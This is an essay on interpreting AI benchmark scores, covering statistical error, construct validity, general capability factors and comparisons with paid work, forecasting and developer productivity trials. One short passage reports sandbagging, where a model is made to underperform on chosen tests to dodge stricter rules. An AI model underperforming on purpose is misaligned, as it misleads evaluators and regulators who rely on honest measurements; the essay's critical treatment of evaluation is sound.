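A developer can run the same test with many prompts, tools and effort levels and publish the best result. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points above the true level on average. The developer can remove this bias by choosing the setting on one half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

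Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because developers seldom say how many settings they tried, but independent runs give some idea. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compares its own results with those of the developers. In its tests, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a plain set-up and 54.7% with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, while OpenAI reported 57.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the independent test, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic reported. The gaps may come from selection or from ordinary differences in equipment, time limits and tools.

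Chance matters even with a single setting, because a different set of questions would have given a different score. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, and the questions are independent, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 75% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. The score is therefore consistent with a true level from 69% to 81%, and another model that scores 78% may be no better. GPQA Diamond is about this size, with 198 questions.

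With 500 questions the margin is smaller. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points if the two results are treated as independent. Because both models were tested on the same problems, comparing them problem by problem would normally narrow the margin. Running every question several times also helps a little, because it averages out the variation in a model's own answers, but running 200 questions three times gives a less precise estimate than running 600 different questions once.

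None of this arithmetic detects contamination or a bad answer key. A memorised test can produce a very precise wrong number.

### Construct validity in 445 benchmarks

The formula for the margin of error also treats the questions as a random sample of everything the test is supposed to cover, which they rarely are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their questions.

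Their review is the broadest evidence on how benchmark makers work. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each: what ability the benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks represented that ability, how the makers scored the answers, and what they claimed from the results.

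About 22% of the papers did not define the ability. Among those that did, 47.8% of the definitions were disputed, such as those of "harmlessness" or "reasoning". So only about two in five papers defined the ability in a way that most researchers would accept. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from whatever was readily available (a convenience sample), and for another 27.0%, some did. Only 16.0% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

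A convenience sample can make a score misleading in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence of ability on problems with large, awkward numbers, where language models have struggled.

The eight recommendations mostly follow from these findings. Makers of a benchmark should define the ability and isolate it from others, such as writing answers in a required format. They should choose questions that represent the whole range of the task and state the limits of any material they reuse. They should check for contamination, keep some questions secret, report uncertainty, and study models' mistakes. Finally, they should argue explicitly that the task measures the ability. Bean and colleagues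 apply the list to GSM8K and judge that it is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that contamination has probably inflated its scores. They have more reservations about treating it as a test of "logical reasoning".

The review has limits. When a second reviewer assessed 46 papers, agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it counts an obscure benchmark as heavily as a famous one. The review shows that makers have rarely done the work that would justify trusting a test's name, but the name may still be right, since a paper that omits a definition or a statistical test can still describe a good benchmark.

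### When a score understates ability

Scores can also be too low, and not only because of broken questions.

Models do better when they can use more computation on a problem. Cursor ran Claude Opus 4.8 at five effort levels on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the test in several programming languages, with lookups blocked. The score rose with each level, from 74.4% at the lowest to 82.0% at the highest. Tools can matter much more. In the CAIS tests, the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 37.4% of SWE-bench Pro with the plain set-up and 52.1% with Codex. Scores also rose significantly in February 2026 when Epoch AI improved the tools and raised the limits in its own version of SWE-bench Verified.

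A model may even underperform on purpose, which is usually called sandbagging. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission review about 110 critical studies and include sandbagging among their concerns. They cite studies showing that developers can program a model to underperform on chosen tests. A developer might do this if a high score would bring the model under stricter rules.

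A valid success shows that the model can do the task in at least one set-up, but a failure shows only that it didn't in the set-up tested. For someone worried about the most a model could do, the most useful score is its best one with good tools and a generous budget, while someone deciding whether to buy it needs the score at the settings they intend to pay for.

### Whether new questions settle the matter

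A good reply to concerns about contamination is that models also do well on questions they cannot have seen. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year. In 2025 its official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones (Epoch AI, *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, 2026), and Google DeepMind's system earned a gold-medal score.

A more recent test measures how much scores fall when familiar questions change. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and alters the requirements or the starting code, sometimes only by requiring lowercase file names. In November 2026 *Benchleaking* tested two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are large, but their exact size is uncertain with only 89 tasks, and some of the loss may be because the altered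 tasks are harder. Both models still kept more than four-fifths of their scores, which they could hardly have done by reciting old solutions.

This refutes the strong version of the objection, that high scores are nothing but memory. Memory could still inflate any particular score, as ERNIE's fall from first to last shows. Outsiders also can't inspect private questions for faults, and outside inspection exposed the faults in SWE-bench Pro within a day. New questions can still allow shortcuts if their writers follow the same habits as before.

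Spiesberger and colleagues found that models improved on unseen questions after training on reworded versions of other questions from the same test. Those gains were real by the usual standard, since nobody had leaked the answers, but they mostly didn't carry over to other benchmarks. To find out whether a skill extends beyond one test, researchers have to compare scores across different tests, for example by looking for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between them.

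## Ask whether skill on the test carries over to other tasks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. This tendency is usually measured by the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, while 1 means that it predicts the other score exactly. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reports correlations of about 0.26 to 0.69 between the parts of an ability test. Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores.

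A person's score on a vocabulary test therefore gives some information about their arithmetic. The same may not be true of models' scores on benchmarks, but the evidence on people is a useful comparison.

### What a score predicts about a person

A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict a later result outside the test, usually expressed as a correlation. The best-known estimate for tests of general mental ability and job performance is 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 people, and reported 0.22.

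Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the test explains, so a test with a correlation of 0.3 explains about 9% of the variance in job performance. The test looks more useful when measured by how often it identifies the better of two workers. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two random applicants will be the better worker with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

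| Estimate | Correlation | Variance explained | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

Odds of 60 to 40 will help an employer who hires hundreds of people, but they are of little use for predicting how one particular person will turn out.

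The old estimate was too high because of a statistical correction. A company that hires only high scorers never sees how low scorers would have done, which makes the correlation among its employees look too weak, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had taken the size of this adjustment from studies of job applicants, where the problem is often serious. They had also applied it to studies of existing employees, which made up about 80% of the total, even though the employers in those studies had mostly not used the test for hiring. Critics reply that the problem can also be serious in studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree, but think the conditions for it are rare. The further drop to 0.22 may reflect changes in work, since the older data came largely from manufacturing and modern jobs depend more on teamwork.

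Even among people, tests that resemble the job predict performance better than general ones. Structured interviews rank first in the revised ranking, at 0.42, and job knowledge tests and work samples also predict performance better than tests of general ability. General ability is a stronger guide to how well people learn. Sackett and colleagues still consider it the best predictor for jobs with long and expensive training, although they had not rechecked the training studies for the same error.

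### Early scores and later discoveries

For rarer achievements, the best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children for decades. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,650 people who were in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at age 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. The whole group had published 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books and secured 681 patents, according to the abstract, as quoted in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a blog post by one of the participants.

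In *Who rises to the top?*, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before they were 13. By age 38, 44% had doctorates (Vanderbilt University, 2014), compared with under 2% of the general population.

Some psychologists have suspected that ability stops mattering above a certain threshold. To check, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 people from the top 1% into quarters by their scores at age 13 and compared their accomplishments more than 25 years later. They conclude that no such threshold exists, and Wai and Brown also find little consistent evidence for one. But ability may not explain all of the difference in accomplishments, because a high score also helps a child get into a good university and then a good laboratory.

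A test can predict rare achievements and still miss most of the people who make them. Suppose test scores and achievement follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.3. Then about 6% of the people in the top 1% on the test will also be in the top 1% for achievement. That is six times the rate for people picked at random, but 94% of the top achievers will have scored below the top 1% on the test. The precocious youth study followed only the people it had selected, so it can't show how many high achievers scored below its cut-off.

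Some people miss the cut-off because the test leaves out what they are good at. Lubinski and Kell write that talent searches "focus on the assessment of mathematical and verbal ability", in a passage that a New York Times opinion article quotes and ExpertFile's *David Lubinski* page reproduces. But spatial ability, the skill of picturing and manipulating shapes in the mind, matters too. In a separate American study, 45% of people who earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics had been in the top 4% on spatial ability 11 years earlier, according to *Measuring Spatial Ability for Talent Identification, Educational Assessment, and Support*. A child with superb spatial ability but merely good verbal skills could easily fail to qualify for a talent search.

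In the general population, the correlation between ability test scores and creative achievement is only about 0.2, even after correcting for measurement error, and most of the underlying studies rely on self-reported achievements. With a correlation that low, it should be common for straight-A students to become mediocre researchers, as Thomas Wolf says he did.

### The general factor in models

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat models as the people and benchmarks as the tests, then search for the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. The first such study, Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, which it labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. They include Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like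 capabilities in large language models* (2023), the factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and Krakauer's paper.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the largest factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Revealing the structure* | 29 | 27 | 33% (of the variance the tests share) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
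| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The *ADELE technical blog* points out that the shares differ partly because each study used different models and a limited range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger and more varied collection of benchmarks and found that the first component explained about half the variance.

Most of these figures are higher than the 40% to 60% found in people. They may be higher simply because models differ in age and size, and newer and larger ones do better at nearly everything. Similarly, scores for reading and throwing a ball would correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 14, because older children are better at both, but the correlation might almost vanish among ten-year-olds. The higher figures therefore don't necessarily mean that a test score is more informative about a model than about a person.

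The median correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's data, based on how models rank on them, is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models correlate more strongly than they would if all the models were equally recent, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

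Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting the score that a model's release date would predict from its actual score. The general factor's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%. His results also show signs that later models were more specialised. On four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

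His second argument for specialisation is less convincing. Once he removes the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative, with an average of −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce an average close to that. After we subtract a general factor to which five tests contribute about equally, a model that is left above average on one test must be left below average on others. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts across tests, their average correlation has to be about −1/4.

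### Separating size from ability

Release date is only a rough stand-in for a model's size, which researchers usually measure by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Kearns (2026), a co-author of the review of 445 benchmarks, tries to deal with size directly in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The thesis uses the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

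Kearns starts from two existing methods, factor analysis and scaling laws. Factor analysis allows for measurement error, so a faulty question or a lucky guess need not count as a difference in ability. But it doesn't account for model size, so what it identifies as an ability may just be size. Scaling laws predict scores from model size. The version Kearns examines extracts abilities from benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error, so the quirks of a particular test can be counted as real skills.

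The structured capabilities model combines the two methods in two steps:

ability = a × log(size) + remainder

adjusted score = b × ability + measurement error

The statistical model includes five abilities. It estimates a separate *a* for each ability and a separate *b* for each combination of ability and task. The remainder allows two AI models of the same size to differ in ability. The adjustment to the scores stretches the ends of the percentage scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%.

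Before fitting this model, Kearns checked how much of the agreement between tasks was due to size. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing what size would predict. Ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first is strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of several changes. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a single general factor.

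The thesis's own results don't support a conclusion that strong. Kearns also fitted a version that used the adjusted scores but had no information about size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. So adjusting the scores broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. A general dimension also remains after removing size. The largest dimension accounts for about 62% of the total variance in the original scores and about 49% in what is left.

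Kearns also tested the method's predictions by hiding one task at a time. The method estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18 tasks. It then used the weakest 80% of performers to estimate how those abilities related to the hidden task, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the rival method, which ignores measurement error. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task.

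Predictions from size alone did much worse, with an error of 3.56, and this result is more robust. Scores on 18 tasks evidently contain information about the nineteenth that size does not. But all 19 tasks come from one benchmark and have a similar format, so this shows only that skill carries over between fairly similar tests.

### Why a correlation does not show that training transfers

Training a model to code better won't necessarily improve its chemistry, even if every model in a sample that is good at coding is also good at chemistry. An invented example shows why.

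Suppose each unit of coding data adds 20 points to a model's coding score, each unit of chemistry data adds 20 points to its chemistry score, and neither kind of data affects the other score. Customers want both skills, so developers buy equal amounts of each.

| Model | Units of coding data | Units of chemistry data | Coding score | Chemistry score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
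| B | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 80 | 80 |

The correlation between the scores is 1, and a factor analysis would find a general factor that explains 100% of the variance. Yet the two skills are linked only by the developers' budgets. If B's developer adds two units of coding data and nothing else, B's coding score rises from 40 to 80, but its chemistry score stays at 40, where the other models would lead us to expect 80. Even with this new version added to the sample, the correlation is 0.74, so someone who looked only at the scores would get little warning that one skill can improve without the other.

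Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation of why benchmark scores rise together. Under the alternative, "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. Both explanations predict roughly the same scores.

Epoch found one piece of evidence for the contingent explanation, though it considers that evidence weak. The second-largest component in its data, after the general one, was only borderline significant. It separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding.

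A researcher could distinguish between the explanations by training one copy of a model on coding, leaving another copy alone, and testing both on chemistry. Spiesberger and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with reworded benchmark questions. Most of the gains did not carry over, but training on near-copies of one test is about the narrowest training there is, so this result is only weak evidence about broader programmes.

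### Jagged capability

Researchers call a model's capability jagged when the model does very well on some tasks but fails on others that people find similar or easier. Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The small ones still count, so the total is 190. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems.

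Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in models. A child has to understand addition to solve the original problem, so a child who can solve it will usually also solve the version with the small kiwis.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, offered an explanation in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student but are more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

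He suspects that developers also take inspiration from benchmarks when they design tasks for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. If the resulting skills do not carry over to other tasks, scores will overstate the model's usefulness even if nobody leaked the answers. He thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He noted that a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data a model has, yet does not make the mistakes that models make.

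This view is compatible with a general factor, because the factor describes differences between models, while jaggedness describes differences between one model's results on different tasks. Suppose every model is better at olympiad problems than at ignoring irrelevant details in school arithmetic problems, and the better models are better at both. The scores will then correlate almost perfectly across models, but a superhuman olympiad score still won't show that a model does school arithmetic perfectly. The general factor can be used to predict which of two models will probably do better on a new test, but not how well either will do compared with a person.

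More recent evidence suggests that training generalises better than the example of the first student implies. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game Epoch keeps secret, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, where models must rebuild entire programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Epoch is less sure about tasks further from the training data, especially those whose answers are hard to check.

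A high test score may not show that a model can learn from experience. Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game repeatedly, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence of improvement. A person who starts badly at an unfamiliar job usually gets better at it within weeks, and a person's test score partly predicts that improvement. For a model, the same score may describe only how well it does when it starts.

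### When a broad index is good enough

People who rely on benchmarks can answer that they don't need to know why scores rise together, because combining many tests makes the flaws of any one matter less. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by placing models on a single scale, which Epoch AI can use to estimate a model's score on each benchmark.

The index also agrees well with METR's time horizon, a measure closer to practical work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI reports that the index correlated highly with the logarithm of the time horizon until METR ran out of hard enough tasks. The typical single benchmark explained 62% of the variance in time horizons, less than the index did, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a reader's notes on Epoch's paper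 about the index.

This is good evidence that the index measures something broader than skill at a few exams. It is weaker evidence of usefulness, because METR's measure is also a set of tests and the models covered date from 2019 to 2025, when almost every measure of AI rose. Epoch still lists the link between its index and real-world impact as an open question. The index's scale also has no natural units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 85 to 100.

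Even if the contingent explanation is right and developers have to buy training data for each skill separately, they can still afford to cover a great many skills. A customer who needs one of those skills has no reason to care whether it came from general intelligence or from training data bought for it. The difference matters for tasks that nobody has prepared a model for, because a high index suggests that the model will do well on them only if skills carry over.

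Benchmarks built from paid work resemble real-world tasks even more closely. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to correlate with practical usefulness. But they warn that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

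## Compare the score with results in real work

To test whether a model can do people's work, we would ideally give it jobs that customers have ordered, let those customers decide whether to accept the results, and have professionals do the same jobs for comparison. Each existing study does part of this. The studies also differ in whether the model works alone or helps a person, which matters because a model that does well alone may be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask it.

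### Jobs that a customer has already paid for

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished freelance projects, most of them from people who work through Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, video games, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

An AI agent receives the written brief and the input files and has to deliver the finished product. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. A project passes if a majority of the evaluators say yes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

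In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, about 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheap ones. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupt or empty files or similar technical faults, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, with some in more than one category. One client wanted eight minutes of video and the agent produced eight seconds.

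Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported an automation rate of 41.3% for the model of that name, or about 99 of the 240 projects. The margin of error from the choice of projects is about 6 points either way, far too small to explain the rise from 2.5%, which is no longer the state of the art. But a client would still turn down nearly three in five of the new model's projects.

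The comparison favors professionals more than it appears to. Freelancers chose which of their finished projects to sell to the researchers, so the index leaves out abandoned jobs and work that left clients unhappy. We can't tell what share of the projects a randomly chosen freelancer would have completed.

The grading may instead be too lenient. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgement, which is enough to spot a missing video but perhaps not a subtle mistake in a mechanical design. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful grading, because two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

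The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, gave a very different impression at about the same time. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's version with a human one, without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

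Models nearly match professionals on GDPval but fail almost completely on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues explain that this is because GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, while their own index requires whole projects, many of them visual. GDPval is therefore the better guide for someone who wants a report drafted, and the Remote Labor Index is better for someone who wants an animated film. GDPval's win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A model that writes a better legal brief than a professional four times out of five could still be unusable if the fifth brief would lose the case.

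### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Both of these tests supply the information needed for the job. At work, people often leave out what they assume a competent colleague would know, and models have had trouble working without it. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark designed to measure this in software. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A model's change is judged by whether a maintainer would merge it, meaning accept it into the project. Passing the project's tests isn't enough, and METR found that maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified.

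Some tasks describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug also exists in a parallel part. A thorough programmer looks for the second bug and fixes both. Cognition contrasts these tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0 whose instructions specify nearly everything, including how the program should treat Python's rule that 1 equals True.

Maintainers write the grading criteria in advance instead of inspecting every solution themselves. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the previous version graded solutions with hidden tests and a maintainer's rubric. In version 2.0, a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero, and the others get a weighted score for the criteria they meet. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1%. This is an average, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes. The share of solutions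 that passed every blocking criterion must be at least 49.1%, since no solution can score more than 100%.

The standard may be higher than the one people meet. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Cognition's reviewers often found rare cases the original programmers had missed, so some of the accepted human work would presumably lose marks.

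Anthropic's results allow a rough comparison between an exam and work, because they cover the same models on both:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 32.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 42.8% | 20.8% |

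The model with the best exam score is also the best at both kinds of work. But GPT-6 Astra, which has the lowest exam score by a wide margin, beats Fable 5.1 clearly on code and narrowly on freelance projects. The size of a gain on the exam is also a poor guide to the size of the gain at work. The exam score rose by less than 9 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while the automation rate more than doubled. Four models from two companies are too few for a meaningful correlation, but they do show that you can't convert one score into the other.

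Even two tests of the same kind of work can show very different gaps between models. On FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, Opus scored 45.5% and Kimi scored 17.7%. A buyer who saw only the older results might have thought the two models were nearly interchangeable.

### Questions that have no answer yet

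In forecasting, contamination is impossible unless an answer leaks early, because the events haven't happened yet. The website Metaculus posts questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in the next quarter. Forecasts are judged by what happens, so there is no expert answer key that could be wrong. Professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems during the same period.

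Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
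| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far from statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good (p = 0.935). Some professionals may still be better than any bot, since four of the ten beat every bot individually. The result also applies only to the best bots, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

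The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 the bot laertes was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. When the cup ended in September, an AI had won for the first time. AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

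The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reasonably objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would do on today's questions. Metaculus avoids this problem because its professionals are still competing, and it also finds models and people about equal. I therefore think the objection gives little reason to doubt that the best systems are now close to the best people.

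These results cover conventional questions, which ask whether or how much something will happen. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that researchers still need to find out how well AI does on other kinds, such as conditional questions. A manager usually needs a conditional forecast, for example how sales would change if the company raised its prices. Alexander adds that the leading forecasters are mostly specialised systems and that general models are about six months behind them.

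### Developers with and without AI

Most people who use AI at work use it for part of a job, rather than handing over the whole job or competing with the model. To measure how much AI helps them, researchers can run a randomized controlled trial, in which chance determines who uses AI or which tasks they use it for.

METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects the developers had known for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When the developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys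 that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the estimates don't establish on their own that AI made either group faster.

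METR still thinks that it probably did, and that the estimates are too low. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Suppose a developer has six tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and four that take 20 hours each without it and 2 hours with it. AI reduces the total from 110 hours to 38, a saving of 65%. If the developer keeps the four long tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

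The tools had also changed, and by late 2025 many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Some did other work while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design. Every participant did the same task with a randomly assigned AI model, so nobody had to work without AI or could hold back tasks. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, on which success is easy to measure. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

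### A model that lacks the ability and a person who cannot use it

When people do badly on a task with a model's help, the model may be unable to do the task, or the people may be unable to get the answer out of it. METR's developer trials can't separate these explanations because no model worked on the tasks alone, but a University of Oxford trial of medical advice could, since it also tested the models without users.

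Andrew Bean and his colleagues describe the trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

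| | Models alone | People using a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group at naming conditions or choosing what to do. At naming conditions, participants scored more than 60 points lower than the models did alone, so the models' medical knowledge was clearly not the problem. Some participants left out important symptoms, and some didn't adopt a correct suggestion from the model. At choosing what to do, the models were mediocre even alone, so perfect communication would have raised the participants' score only to about 56%.

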